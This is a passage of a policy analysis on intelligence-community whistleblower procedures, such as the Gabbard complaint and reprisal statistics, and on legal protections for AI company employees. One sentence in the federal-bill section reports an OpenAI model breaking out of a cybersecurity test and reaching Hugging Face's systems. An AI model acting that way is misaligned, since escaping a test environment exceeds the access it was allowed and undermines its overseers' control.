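He also argued that showing the complaint to the Gang of Eight had satisfied the duty to notify Congress. This argument is much weaker, because the statute lets the employee submit the complaint to "either or both" of the intelligence committees, and only four of the eight leaders sit on them. Reading the complaint is also no substitute for meeting the whistleblower. The lawyers wrote that their client disagreed with Fox's description of the complaint, and a committee that had only the complaint and Fox's letter would not learn why.

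Dever's third argument was that the complainant could tell Congress about the "fact of" the complaint but not its contents. He confused any complainant's right to tell a committee member that they have filed with the separate right to submit the report itself, which this complainant had been trying to use since June.

Finally, Dever blamed the complainant for the difficulty, saying they had put highly classified intelligence in the intake form. The lawyers denied this and said that the form was one page long and that the compartmented evidence was added later at the investigators' request. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even on Dever's account, though, the complainant had given secret evidence to an inspector general legally entitled to receive it, and the statute does not remove the right to go to Congress when the evidence is unusually secret.

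The lawyers gave Gabbard until February 13 and threatened to sue, although they would have had to get past the 1998 Act's bar on judicial review.

### Executive privilege over the underlying report

The Gang of Eight read heavily redacted copies, so some members asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint. On February 13, Gabbard's office told Democratic staff that it could not provide an unredacted version because of an "assertion of executive privilege" over portions of it, according to The New Republic, citing the Wall Street Journal.

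Warner and Himes called this unprecedented. They wrote that agencies had long given intelligence reports to the committees, and that executive privilege typically protects the deliberations of the President and senior advisers. They could not confirm that the report concerned Kushner, but noted that he was not a senior administration official. Agencies also routinely hide the names of Americans in intelligence reports, so they could protect a name without withholding the text. Warner and Himes asked whether Trump had personally asserted the privilege, when, and on what basis, and if he had not, who had. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, made a similar point in a comment carried by AlterNet's *Trump’s DNI blocked whistleblower claims about her from lawmakers*. He said that officials rarely use the privilege against the Gang of Eight, and that it is hard to justify for conversations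 that involve nobody in the White House.

The administration might still argue that the redacted passages reveal protected communications, since foreigners on an intercepted call could have repeated what a President or an adviser had told someone in confidence. Warner and Himes could not rule this out because they had not seen the passages. But the argument would justify withholding only the lines that repeated such remarks, and the administration would have to say that someone with authority had made the claim. Without an answer to the two lawmakers' questions, Congress could not tell whether the President had decided to withhold the passages or his lawyers had done so as a precaution.

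The privilege claim matters for later complainants because it hinders a complaint even after it has reached Congress. Lawmakers have little chance of judging whether a report was improperly restricted if they cannot see it.

### How much the two inspectors general settled

Republican leaders regarded the complaint as discredited. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House committee, read it and said he agreed with Johnson that it was not credible. He added that Fox's review had reached the same conclusion. Tom Cotton, his Senate counterpart, dismissed it as an attempt by the President's critics to undermine his policies.

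They have good support on the first allegation. Johnson was a career official who had begun as acting ICIG under President Biden and had no obvious reason to protect Gabbard. Fox wrote that the complainant could not have known why officials limited the report's distribution and had only speculated. He added that "numerous permissible reasons exist" for limiting the circulation of very sensitive intelligence. If the press accounts are accurate, one such reason might be reluctance to circulate foreign gossip about a member of the President's family.

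Crawford nevertheless claimed more in his statement than Johnson found, because she never rejected the second allegation. His own reading of the complaint is weaker evidence than it seems, because he saw a redacted copy. Warner also saw a redacted copy and said the redactions were too heavy for him to judge the complaint's credibility.

Fox went further than Johnson and said that if the matter came to him now, he would probably find that it was not an urgent concern. One of his reasons was that the ICIG's office had closed the file in June 2025 and taken no further steps. That is a poor reason, because an office's decision to stop investigating is weak evidence of how serious the allegation was. Suppressing intelligence for political purposes would, if proved, be a serious abuse in the operation of an intelligence activity, and it fits the definition of an urgent concern better than the Ukraine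 call did.

Fox's previous job made his opinion harder to accept as neutral. According to his official Office of the Director of National Intelligence biography, *Chris Fox*, he was a senior adviser to Gabbard and ran one of her offices before the Senate confirmed him in a 51–47 party-line vote. The law requires the President to choose an ICIG without regard to political affiliation, but evidently this doesn't exclude someone who has just worked for the DNI.

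Fox handled the complaint better than his critics might have expected. He pressed for its delivery, set out the delays in a letter that the public could read, and let Johnson's ruling stand. PBS News' *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* reported that he sent the complaint to lawmakers out of respect for Johnson's decision. In the same letter, he told those lawmakers that the complaint did not deserve their attention, and Gabbard's office published the letter in her defense.

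The outcome depended a good deal on who was ICIG in June 2025. The ICIG alone decides whether a complaint is urgent, so if Fox had held the post when the employee filed, he could have ended the procedure by finding that the complaint was not.

### The two blockages compared

| | 2019 Ukraine complaint | 2025 Gabbard complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Who blocked it | Acting DNI Joseph Maguire, on legal advice | Gabbard's office, which gave no guidance, and then a White House privilege review |
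| On what ground | It was not an urgent concern under the OLC opinion | Classification, the shutdown, changes of staff and possible executive privilege |
| For how long | 23 days past a seven-day deadline | 241 days from the request to delivery, with no deadline |
| What ended the delay | Atkinson told the committees, Schiff made the dispute public, and Trump released the documents | Fox raised it with Gabbard, and she approved limited access after the White House review |

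The delay was longer under Gabbard than under Maguire, even though her office had the weaker legal position. Maguire had a written opinion from the Justice Department and had visibly missed a deadline, which gave Schiff something definite to attack. Gabbard's office had no comparable opinion, but it also had no deadline, so before February nobody could name the day on which she had broken the law.

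Publicity probably did less to end the second delay than the first. Gabbard approved the complaint's delivery three days before The Wall Street Journal revealed the complaint on February 2, although she may have known by then that the newspaper was asking about it. Disclosure was also narrower in 2026, when eight leaders and some of their staff got a supervised look at a redacted copy, than in 2019, when the committees received the complaint and the public could soon read most of it.

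### After February 2026

On February 24, Warner and Himes wrote that the complainant still had no guidance, and asked Gabbard to provide it. Her last day as DNI was June 18, according to *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI* (Bolt, 2026). There is no public sign that she answered the letter or that any successor has given the complainant directions. The duty to give directions belongs to the office of DNI, so the request did not lapse when she left. A successor not accused in the complaint has less reason to ignore the request, but one who serves the same President would still face the privilege claim. In his unclassified testimony to the House committee that June, *Statement for the Record* (Fox, 2026), Fox acknowledged "systemic delays" in his office's handling of urgent-concern complaints but did not mention the case.

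Later complainants may not get as far as asking for guidance. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) covers the six months to March 31, 2026, nearly all of them under Fox. His office received seven urgent-concern complaints in that time and sent none of them to Congress:

- Fox ruled that three were not urgent concerns.
- Two came from people who were not eligible to use the procedure.
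- One complainant withdrew.
- One complaint was still open.

A flowchart in the report shows why the first group matters. If the ICIG finds a complaint urgent but not credible, the complainant may still go to the committees with the DNI's guidance. If the ICIG finds it not urgent, the procedure ends.

One of the three complaints was plainly a personal employment grievance, which does not belong in this procedure. Fox rejected the other two largely because the evidence was weak. He ruled that an alleged abuse of authority was not an urgent concern partly because the complainant had no firsthand knowledge of officials' intentions and was speculating about their motives. He had criticized the Gabbard complaint in almost the same terms. The other complaint alleged that an official had ordered spying on Americans. Fox cited contradictory witnesses, a lack of records, and testimony from the complainant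 and others that no spying took place.

Congress created a separate test for evidence, whether the complaint appears credible, and gave employees whose complaints fail it a way to reach the committees. Employees lose that route if the ICIG treats thin evidence as a reason to call a complaint not urgent. Fox could argue that a problem has to exist before it can be "serious or flagrant", so an inspector general must consider the evidence when deciding whether a concern is urgent. He also said that he might look further into the alleged abuse of authority because new evidence had arrived after the 14 days.

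## What happened to people who complained

The Ukraine complainant and the employee who complained about Gabbard remain officially anonymous, so the public cannot easily judge how much reporting harmed them. Some older NSA cases are better documented, and inspectors general publish figures on how they decide reprisal claims.

### Thomas Drake

Drake became a senior executive at the NSA in 2001. He thought the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer, a large program for sifting digital communications, when its own engineers had built a cheaper system with better privacy safeguards. He also believed some of the agency's surveillance after the September 11 attacks was illegal. He raised these concerns with his superiors, the NSA's IG and staff of the congressional intelligence committees. In 2002 three former NSA employees and a former House committee staffer asked the Defense Department's IG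 to investigate Trailblazer, and Drake supplied evidence from inside the agency.

The complaint had merit. The Defense Department IG warned in a 2004 audit, later released with much of the text redacted, that the NSA might be building a less capable system that would take longer and cost more. The NSA eventually abandoned Trailblazer.

Drake also gave a Baltimore Sun reporter information that he said was unclassified. FBI agents searched his home in 2007, and in 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten felony counts. Five were for keeping national defense information in breach of the Espionage Act, and the others were for obstruction and false statements. In June 2011, days before the trial, prosecutors agreed to drop all ten. Drake, who had by then lost his career in intelligence, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. The judge sentenced him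 to a year's probation and community service, and rebuked the government for taking so long.

Drake came to investigators' attention through a leak inquiry, though people often cite him as someone the government prosecuted for using official channels. No whistleblower law protected his contact with a reporter. His work with the IG did not help him either. His defense said he had kept some of the papers in the indictment because of that work, but prosecutors charged him anyway.

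In 2007, FBI agents searched the homes of the four people who had signed the 2002 complaint, while looking for the source of a New York Times story on warrantless wiretapping. Prosecutors never charged any of them. The searches are worrying for someone who wants to stay within the rules, because a signed complaint identifies people who know about a secret program and object to it, which gives leak investigators an obvious place to start.

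### Edward Snowden and George Ellard

When Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, President Obama pointed to his earlier reforms to the whistleblower system, Truthout reported. Snowden replied that those reforms did not protect contractors like him.

In a 2016 report, the House Intelligence Committee said it had found no evidence that Edward Snowden raised concerns about surveillance with any oversight official, although he knew how to. In his one relevant message to NSA lawyers, he asked whether executive orders could override statutes. The committee added that it routinely received disclosures from contractors under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, and that the laws of the time would have protected Snowden if he had made one.

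The committee was right that Snowden had a lawful way to report. Its claim that he would have been protected is much weaker, because contractors had no specific protection against reprisal until 2018. A complaint probably wouldn't have changed much, either. The intelligence committees already knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and a secret court had approved it. An inspector general could have treated Snowden's objection as a disagreement about policy, though a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorized the program.

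The NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, was the natural person inside the agency for Snowden to complain to. In February 2014 Ellard told an audience at Georgetown University that Snowden could have come to him and would have had the same protection as anyone else. POGO reported in December 2016 that an external review panel had since found that Ellard had retaliated against an NSA whistleblower. The agency's director, Michael Rogers, proposed to fire him. Ellard appealed, and the Defense Department reportedly reversed the finding.

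The panel in this case worked better than its critics might have predicted. Three inspectors general found against a peer, and the agency head acted on their finding although he was free to ignore it. But the government published neither the panel's decision nor the department's reversal. As a result, neither outsiders nor employees deciding whether to trust the NSA's inspector general could tell whether the department had corrected a mistake or protected a senior official.

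### What the published figures show

Most reprisal claims never make the news. The best public evidence about them comes from the reports that inspectors general send to Congress every six months.

The NSA Office of the Inspector General closed eight reprisal investigations between April and September 2025 and found reprisal in one, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). In that case, two NSA employees, one of them senior, had punished a colleague for protected disclosures. They reassigned the colleague, withdrew an appointment to oversee contracts and canceled a cash award. In the other seven investigations, the office cleared ten people, eight of them senior. The office also reported that the NSA had disciplined 36 employees for misconduct of all kinds, but did not say whether the two who retaliated were among them or whether the colleague ever received the award.

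The Intelligence Community Inspector General completed six reprisal investigations between October 2025 and March 2026. It rejected the claims in five, including those of two CIA employees who alleged they were punished for actions that included using the urgent-concern procedure. It partly upheld the sixth claim, from an employee of the DNI's office who alleged that unpaid work and two denied promotions were retaliation, and made one recommendation to that office's chief operating officer. The Inspector General's summary of the period seems to count this case as unsubstantiated, since its totals don't add up otherwise.

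These investigations were slow. Four of the six have case numbers beginning with 23. If that means the office opened them in 2023, each took at least 21 months.

The external review panels appear even slower. In the same six months, the ICIG's office received five new requests for a panel, closed three and was still evaluating 28. At that pace, it would need more than four and a half years to clear the 28, even with no new requests. In February 2026, Fox moved the work to his office's lawyers, which he said would strengthen protection and speed up decisions. He had some reason to reorganize, because a former employee had complained that an official improperly refused someone a panel. Fox found the former employee ineligible to use the urgent-concern procedure, but his office reviewed its handling of panel requests and found room for improvement.

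| Investigations | Reprisal cases completed | Upheld at least in part | What the complainant is known to have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's IG, April to September 2025 | 8 | 1 | Nothing reported |
| ICIG, October 2025 to March 2026 | 6 | 1 | Nothing reported beyond a recommendation |

Together that is two cases out of 14, from two offices over different periods, which is too small a sample to give a success rate for the intelligence community. The biggest gap in the public figures is on remedies. They show how often these offices uphold a claim, but not how often an employee who wins gets a job, promotion or clearance back.

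### The review of 190 cases

A much larger and more damning set of figures comes from a report the government never published. In *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation*, a Daily Beast story, Poulsen (2018) wrote that the ICIG's office spent six months inspecting how six agencies handled reprisal claims, then halted the report in 2017 when it was nearly complete. In the 190 cases the inspectors looked at, the agencies had found for the complainant once, after 742 days. A complaint from 2010 was still waiting for a ruling.

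The review probably existed. A former employee of the ICIG's office who had worked on it confirmed this to The Epoch Times, according to NTD, a related outlet. The figures are much less well supported, because every account of them traces back to the same leaked draft. The National Reconnaissance Office circulated Poulsen's article internally with a note that the successful case came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The note may not be official confirmation, because the article appears to have contained the same detail. Retellings have also introduced errors. NTD, for example, reported the 742 days as an average for all complainants.

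Even if the draft was accurate, "one in 190" is a misleading success rate. The Whistleblowers Blog, which campaigns for stronger protection, reported that the 190 were all the allegations the six agencies received from 2010 through 2016. The agencies investigated only 61 and ruled 57 unsubstantiated. One success in 61 investigations is still very low, but the 129 claims the agencies did not investigate may matter more. They could include both hopeless complaints and good ones that an agency did not want to examine. The draft also covers claims from before Obama's directive of October 2012, when staff had no clear procedure for bringing them.

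The figures are therefore reasonable evidence that agencies rarely upheld reprisal claims in those years, but weak evidence for any exact rate. They provide no evidence about the period after Congress strengthened the law in 2018 and 2022.

The office that halted the review also lost its main advocate for whistleblowers. POGO's *Key Intel Whistleblower Official Fired as Spy Agencies Face Oversight Crisis* reported that Dan Meyer, who led the ICIG's whistleblower protection program, was dismissed in 2018 despite protests from senators.

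### Weak claims or weak review?

A low success rate has two obvious explanations, which call for opposite responses. Most claims may be weak, because people facing discipline for other reasons describe it as reprisal, or investigators who work inside an agency may give its managers the benefit of the doubt.

Some reprisal claims are clearly weak. An earlier report by the Intelligence Community Inspector General describes an employee of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who alleged eight acts of reprisal, ending in dismissal. Five happened before the employee made any protected disclosure, and the employee could not support two of the other three with evidence. Even a fully independent reviewer would have rejected most of these allegations.

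But investigators also get cases wrong. Truthout described two rejected claims that reviewers sent back to the Pentagon and the CIA for reinvestigation. One was from Michael Helms, a former Army intelligence officer who had reported inadequate medical care for civilians working with the military. He was still waiting for a result a decade later. Reopening a case suggests that the first investigation was inadequate, though it does not prove reprisal.

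In 2020, GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that three of the six intelligence IGs it examined had not consistently documented in their reprisal files that they notified complainants as they should. A missing notice could harm a complainant even if the decision was right, because the complainant may need to know that the agency has finished before asking for a review panel.

Outside reviewers could test the two explanations by re-deciding a random sample of rejected claims. If they agreed with nearly all the rejections, the claims were probably weak. The halted ICIG review came closest to such a test, so its loss is regrettable whatever one thinks of the leaked numbers. Panel decisions cannot replace it, because the complainants who get that far are unusually determined and the ICIG chooses which of their cases a panel hears.

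Employees who saw an abuse and said nothing do not appear in case files, so a year with few claims might reflect either good management or widespread fear of reprisal. A high success rate can also mislead, because an agency might uphold a large share of the claims it received if it had frightened off everyone except those with overwhelming evidence.

### Agreements that leave out the right to report

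The nondisclosure agreements that employees sign could keep them quiet. Since 1988, almost every annual spending law has barred agencies from using federal money to implement or enforce such an agreement if it lacks a required statement of whistleblower rights. The statement tells employees that the agreement does not alter their rights to communicate with Congress or to report wrongdoing to an inspector general.

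In August 2026 the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* found that the agency was breaking the rule requiring a whistleblower statement in nondisclosure agreements. Nobody at the NSA was in charge of these agreements, and the agency could not produce a list of them. The investigators searched its systems and found five that it had written itself. Four did not mention whistleblowers. The fifth, the security agreement that new employees sign, mentioned them but did not include the current required text. Five other documents implied a duty of secrecy but were not labeled nondisclosure agreements, and they also lacked the statement.

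The most serious gap concerns compartments, the most closed kind of program. An employee who gains access to one usually reads an electronic briefing sheet and clicks to acknowledge it, and the click counts as signing a nondisclosure agreement. The template for these sheets lacked the statement about the right to report, so employees get no reminder of that right when they enter a compartment.

NSA staff can still learn their rights outside these agreements, although Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2026) described the agency as routinely failing to inform them. New employees sign two standard government forms that contain the required text, and all employees take whistleblower training every year. A defective agreement also cannot cancel statutory rights. The harm is that an employee who rereads the agreement for a particular compartment to check whether it is safe to call the inspector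 general will find only the duty to keep quiet.

The NSA accepted all three of its watchdog's recommendations, including one to find and correct every such agreement. The evaluation grew out of an inquiry by Senator Charles Grassley. After that inquiry, the watchdog's whistleblower coordinator had already told the agency about the problem, but later checked and found that it had not made the necessary changes.

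In 2026 the Trump administration's Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, proposed letting agencies across the government require staff to sign a standard nondisclosure agreement covering nonpublic information. The National Whistleblower Center argued in *NWC Opposes OPM’s Proposed NDA for Federal Employees* (2026) that this would violate both the Whistleblower Protection Act and the First Amendment. The spending law applies to any nondisclosure agreement, so this one would need the same statement of rights. Even with that statement, the agreement would probably make people more cautious about discussing unclassified problems in public. Intelligence staff would notice the change less than others, since they already sign lifelong promises of secrecy.

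### An inspector general who struggles to get evidence

An employee who does report depends on the inspector general to find out what happened. Fox testified to the House committee in June 2026 that his office often could not. The law entitles the office to records at any level of classification, but the agencies control the computer systems. His investigators frequently have to request files from the part of an agency they are investigating, sometimes from the people under suspicion.

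He gave three examples of delay:

- An intelligence employee bought illegal firearm parts from a Chinese company. Fox's office learned of it in February 2023 and waited 19 months for the Justice Department to decline to prosecute, while the employee kept both job and clearance.
- A contractor searched 159 people's security files without permission in 2021. The office waited 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before its first interview, and the contractor stayed in the intelligence community for another 15.
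- A former senior official allegedly used contacts inside the community to influence contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The office opened the case in March 2021 and first interviewed the official in December 2024.

Fox asked Congress for criminal investigators who could preserve evidence and compel testimony. His three examples only partly support this request. None is a reprisal case, and the delay in the first came from waiting for a decision that prosecutors would still have to make if Congress granted the request. He also has more power than his testimony suggests. His office can already subpoena records from people and companies outside the government, such as the former official's new employer, but it issued no subpoenas in the six months to March 2026. It cannot subpoena an intelligence agency, though, which is usually where a whistleblower's evidence is held.

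In January 2026 Fox received an urgent-concern complaint about how one agency had investigated several of the DNI's staff. He asked the agency for its records, including those of its own IG. Days later one of his investigators asked the agency IG's office whether it was reviewing the matter. The office answered that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had begun a review eight days earlier. When the 14-day deadline came, Fox was not confident that he had the evidence he needed.

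The inspector general did not tell the committee how he ruled. But his office's figures show no complaint from that period that he found urgent, so he apparently ruled against this one, which would have ended the procedure. If so, the other office's obstruction hurt the complainant. The deadline stops an inspector general from sitting on a complaint, but it also rewards an agency that can withhold records for two weeks. Congress could fix this without giving anyone police powers, by letting a complaint go to the committees whenever an agency has withheld records the inspector general requested.

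Inspectors general have also become less secure in their own jobs. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that President Trump has fired nearly 20 of them since January 2025 and that his administration put a hold on funding for their joint council. One of those fired was the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office takes complaints from NSA staff. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the first round of firings broke the law but did not reinstate anyone. Lawmakers of both parties expected the administration's moves to discourage whistleblowing, according to *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025). That effect is hard to measure, but employees have less reason to trust an inspector general whom the President can remove for an unwelcome finding.

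### The reform bills

The Senate Intelligence Committee has proposed remedies for many of these problems before. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2022) lists what was in the committee's bill that year:

- A ban on willfully revealing a whistleblower's identity in reprisal for a complaint.
- A private right of action, meaning a right to sue, once the administrative process had finished with a reprisal claim.
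- A way to approach Congress whether or not an inspector general had found the complaint urgent.
- Security officers in the inspectors general's own offices, who would tell complainants confidentially how to take secrets to Congress.
- A broader definition of an urgent concern.

The House committee's bill that year had nothing comparable. Congress enacted the broader definition in December 2022 but not the right to sue or the ban on exposure.

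The right to sue would have been the largest change, because a judge could have given complainants a binding decision from outside the executive branch, which no part of the current system offers. Suing would not have been quick, because complainants would still have had to complete the agency's process first. The government would also certainly have argued that courts may not examine clearance decisions. The right would have been most useful to someone who had lost a promotion or a job for reasons unrelated to a clearance.

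The ban on revealing a complainant's identity covered only disclosures made in reprisal, so a complainant would have had to prove the motive of whoever revealed the name. An official who said the public deserved to know who had accused the President would have had at least an arguable defense.

The security officers proposed in the 2022 bill attracted less attention, but they might have made the most difference in 2025. The employee who complained about Gabbard could have asked one of these officers in the ICIG's office for guidance instead of waiting for Gabbard's. The executive branch would have objected that this took control of secrets away from the DNI. But the officers would have had to know how to protect the material, and the complaint would not have been about their own conduct.

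The Senate committee's bill for 2027 does less. Senator Ron Wyden objected that it omits whistleblower protections. His statement in the Gorge News Center did not list them, but they are most likely the right to sue and the ban on exposure. The bill does set the seven-day limit on waiting for the DNI's guidance, but that would not help anyone whose complaint the ICIG had ruled not urgent.

The House bill, which the committee approved on July 20, 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, focuses on the ICIG. It would give him law enforcement powers, which might help him catch a contractor who snoops through security files. They would do little for an employee whose manager retaliates with a bad performance review, since such retaliation is not usually a crime. An ICIG loyal to the DNI could also turn criminal investigators on a complainant suspected of mishandling secrets.

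Both bills had cleared their committees by August 2026, but neither had become law. In recent years Congress has usually passed the intelligence bill in December as part of the annual defense bill, after the two committees agreed on a single text. Neither committee's bill includes the right to sue, so negotiators would have to add it back at that stage.

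## What protects employees of AI companies

Most people who build advanced AI work for private companies, and a secret government project would probably take much of its staff and its models from those companies. An engineer under contract to an intelligence agency would have the protections against reprisal that Congress extended to contractors in 2018. Other staff depend on the law that covers AI companies. In the United States, their main AI-specific protection is a 2025 California statute, because Congress has not passed a federal equivalent.

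### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from voicing concerns. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protection as one way to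 learn what developers do not publish.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", defined as developers that have trained or begun to train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to meet that test, according to LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

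Any employee of these companies may report a suspected violation of law under an older section of California's labor code. Such violations now include breaches of SB 53's safety rules, which require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and forbid them to mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

Only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no law. The statute defines this employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. LawAI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The definition leaves out contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior.

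The danger must also be catastrophic. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model must do one of three things:

- Give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
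- Evade the control of its developer or user.

This list leaves out most abuses of power. If an official orders a model to read citizens' private messages, that does not count as a catastrophic risk in this sense, however many people it affects. An employee who learned of the spying would have to rely on the older law, which would protect them only if they reasonably believed the spying was illegal.

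Covered employees may report to California's Attorney General, a "federal authority", a supervisor, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The statute does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The statute also does not expressly protect public disclosures. Large developers (those with revenue above $500 million) must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

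An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, and the developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is much harder to meet than the one an intelligence agency faces when it defends revoking a clearance. A California court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees.

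Sayidali and colleagues describe a case from January 2026 in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's test would help an employee in such a dispute because the company would have to prove its explanation. But she would first have to show that her concerns involved a catastrophic risk or a violation of law, and child-safety concerns often involve neither.

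A lawsuit is a more serious threat to an employer than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000, or 0.002 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors across the AI industry, whatever the size of their employer's models. They could report three kinds of problem:

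- A security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.
- A violation of federal law in the development or use of AI.
- A failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the third category with an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Suppose Owen, an engineer at a similar developer, foresees such a breakout and his managers ignore him. SB 53 would protect him only if he were a covered employee and reasonably believed that the breakout threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. The federal bill has no such threshold, but it requires a failure to respond, so it might not protect Owen if he went to a regulator before telling his managers or giving them time to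 act.

Owen could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, or someone in his company with authority to act. If the company punished him, he could file a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, he could sue the company in federal court and have a jury trial. If he won, he would get his job back, double back pay, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force him into arbitration first, which addresses the complaint about OpenAI's agreements.

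The bill has made little progress. In May 2026 BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, still listed the bill's referral to a Senate committee as the last action. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass the standalone bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block, and describes the bill as still pending on November 5. There is no public sign that Congress has enacted either version since.

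The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when the current term ends. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Four of the bill's seven sponsors are Democrats, so its supporters have a good chance of reviving it.

Congress could also weaken California's protections before replacing them. For three years, a House package would override state laws on how developers build AI models, and a co-author's office said these include California's frontier safety law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The original draft included its own whistleblower protections, but if negotiators dropped them and kept the override, employees covered by the frontier law could lose the right to report a danger that breaks no law. California's older whistleblower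 statute would probably survive because it applies to every industry.

### Protection in the European Union

The EU AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive requires member states to provide reporting channels and legal remedies against retaliation. It also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which SB 53 does not. LawAI considers this omission important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

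The protection is of little use in secret government work. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the directive leaves national laws on classified information in place. An engineer in Paris who wanted to report classified evidence would therefore have to follow French secrecy law. If that law did not allow disclosure to the recipient the engineer chose, the directive would not make the disclosure lawful or give the engineer a remedy for being punished.

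### What 30 known cases can show

Better laws matter more if retaliation is common. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from lists of notable cases kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Intelligence was the most common, with six cases, three of them at the NSA.

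Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The range reflects cases with unclear evidence. At least 20 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least 13 percent received death threats. Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43 percent from reporting, and at least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on their reports.

The study included only people who reported successfully and became well known, so these figures do not measure the risk to an employee who discovers wrongdoing today. Suppose 100 employees see an abuse, ten report it, and their company punishes two. If newspapers cover three of the ten, including both who were punished, a study of those three will find a retaliation rate of 67 percent. The true rate is 20 percent among those who reported and 2 percent among all who saw the abuse.

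The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Some of the 90 who said nothing may have done so because managers had already threatened them. The figure for fear has a similar problem. Everyone in the study overcame their fear, so the proportion of silent witnesses whom fear deterred could be much higher. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favors successful and famous cases. They looked for evidence about colleagues who stayed silent but found little.

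The study is more useful for understanding how people report. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their organization, but at least 83 percent had gone outside it by their last report. A law that protected only internal complaints would therefore have left many of them unprotected when they reported externally.

### Rewards, broad protection and developers' secrets

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill pays whistleblowers. Beri and Baker recommend giving them a share of any penalty, as US financial regulators do, with awards of 10 to 30 percent. An AI researcher who reports may give up an unusually well-paid career, and experiments suggest that rewards make people more likely to come forward.

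Critics worry that rewards encourage false reports and may displace moral motives. The evidence on motives is mixed. False reports are mainly a problem if investigators cannot sort them from true ones, and sorting takes staff. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people.

A share of the penalty would also be too small under SB 53. A developer that breaks its safety rules can be fined at most $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower would get at most $300,000 for one violation, much less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. In a government project, a whistleblower might get nothing, because an agency that abused a model would not normally pay a fine.

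The case for protecting more people is stronger than the case for a narrow rule. A contractor who tests a model may see a danger before any employee does, and developers have a reason to hire contractors for sensitive work if the rule leaves them out. LawAI notes that a narrow rule has one advantage, because safety specialists are likely to make better-informed reports. But investigators can reject poor reports from contractors, and they won't receive good ones if contractors are afraid to make them.

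Developers can reasonably object that broad reporting rights put valuable secrets at risk. A thief could use a report about weak security to steal a model. The federal bill lets an employee send such a report to any member of Congress and sets no rules for how the member's office must store it. Even an honest whistleblower might reveal more about a model's design than an investigator needs.

SB 53 addresses part of the security concern by exempting employees' reports from California's public records law and requiring state officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing them on. Congress could add similar rules to the federal bill and name a few offices equipped to receive technical evidence. These changes would address the concern better than limiting who may report.

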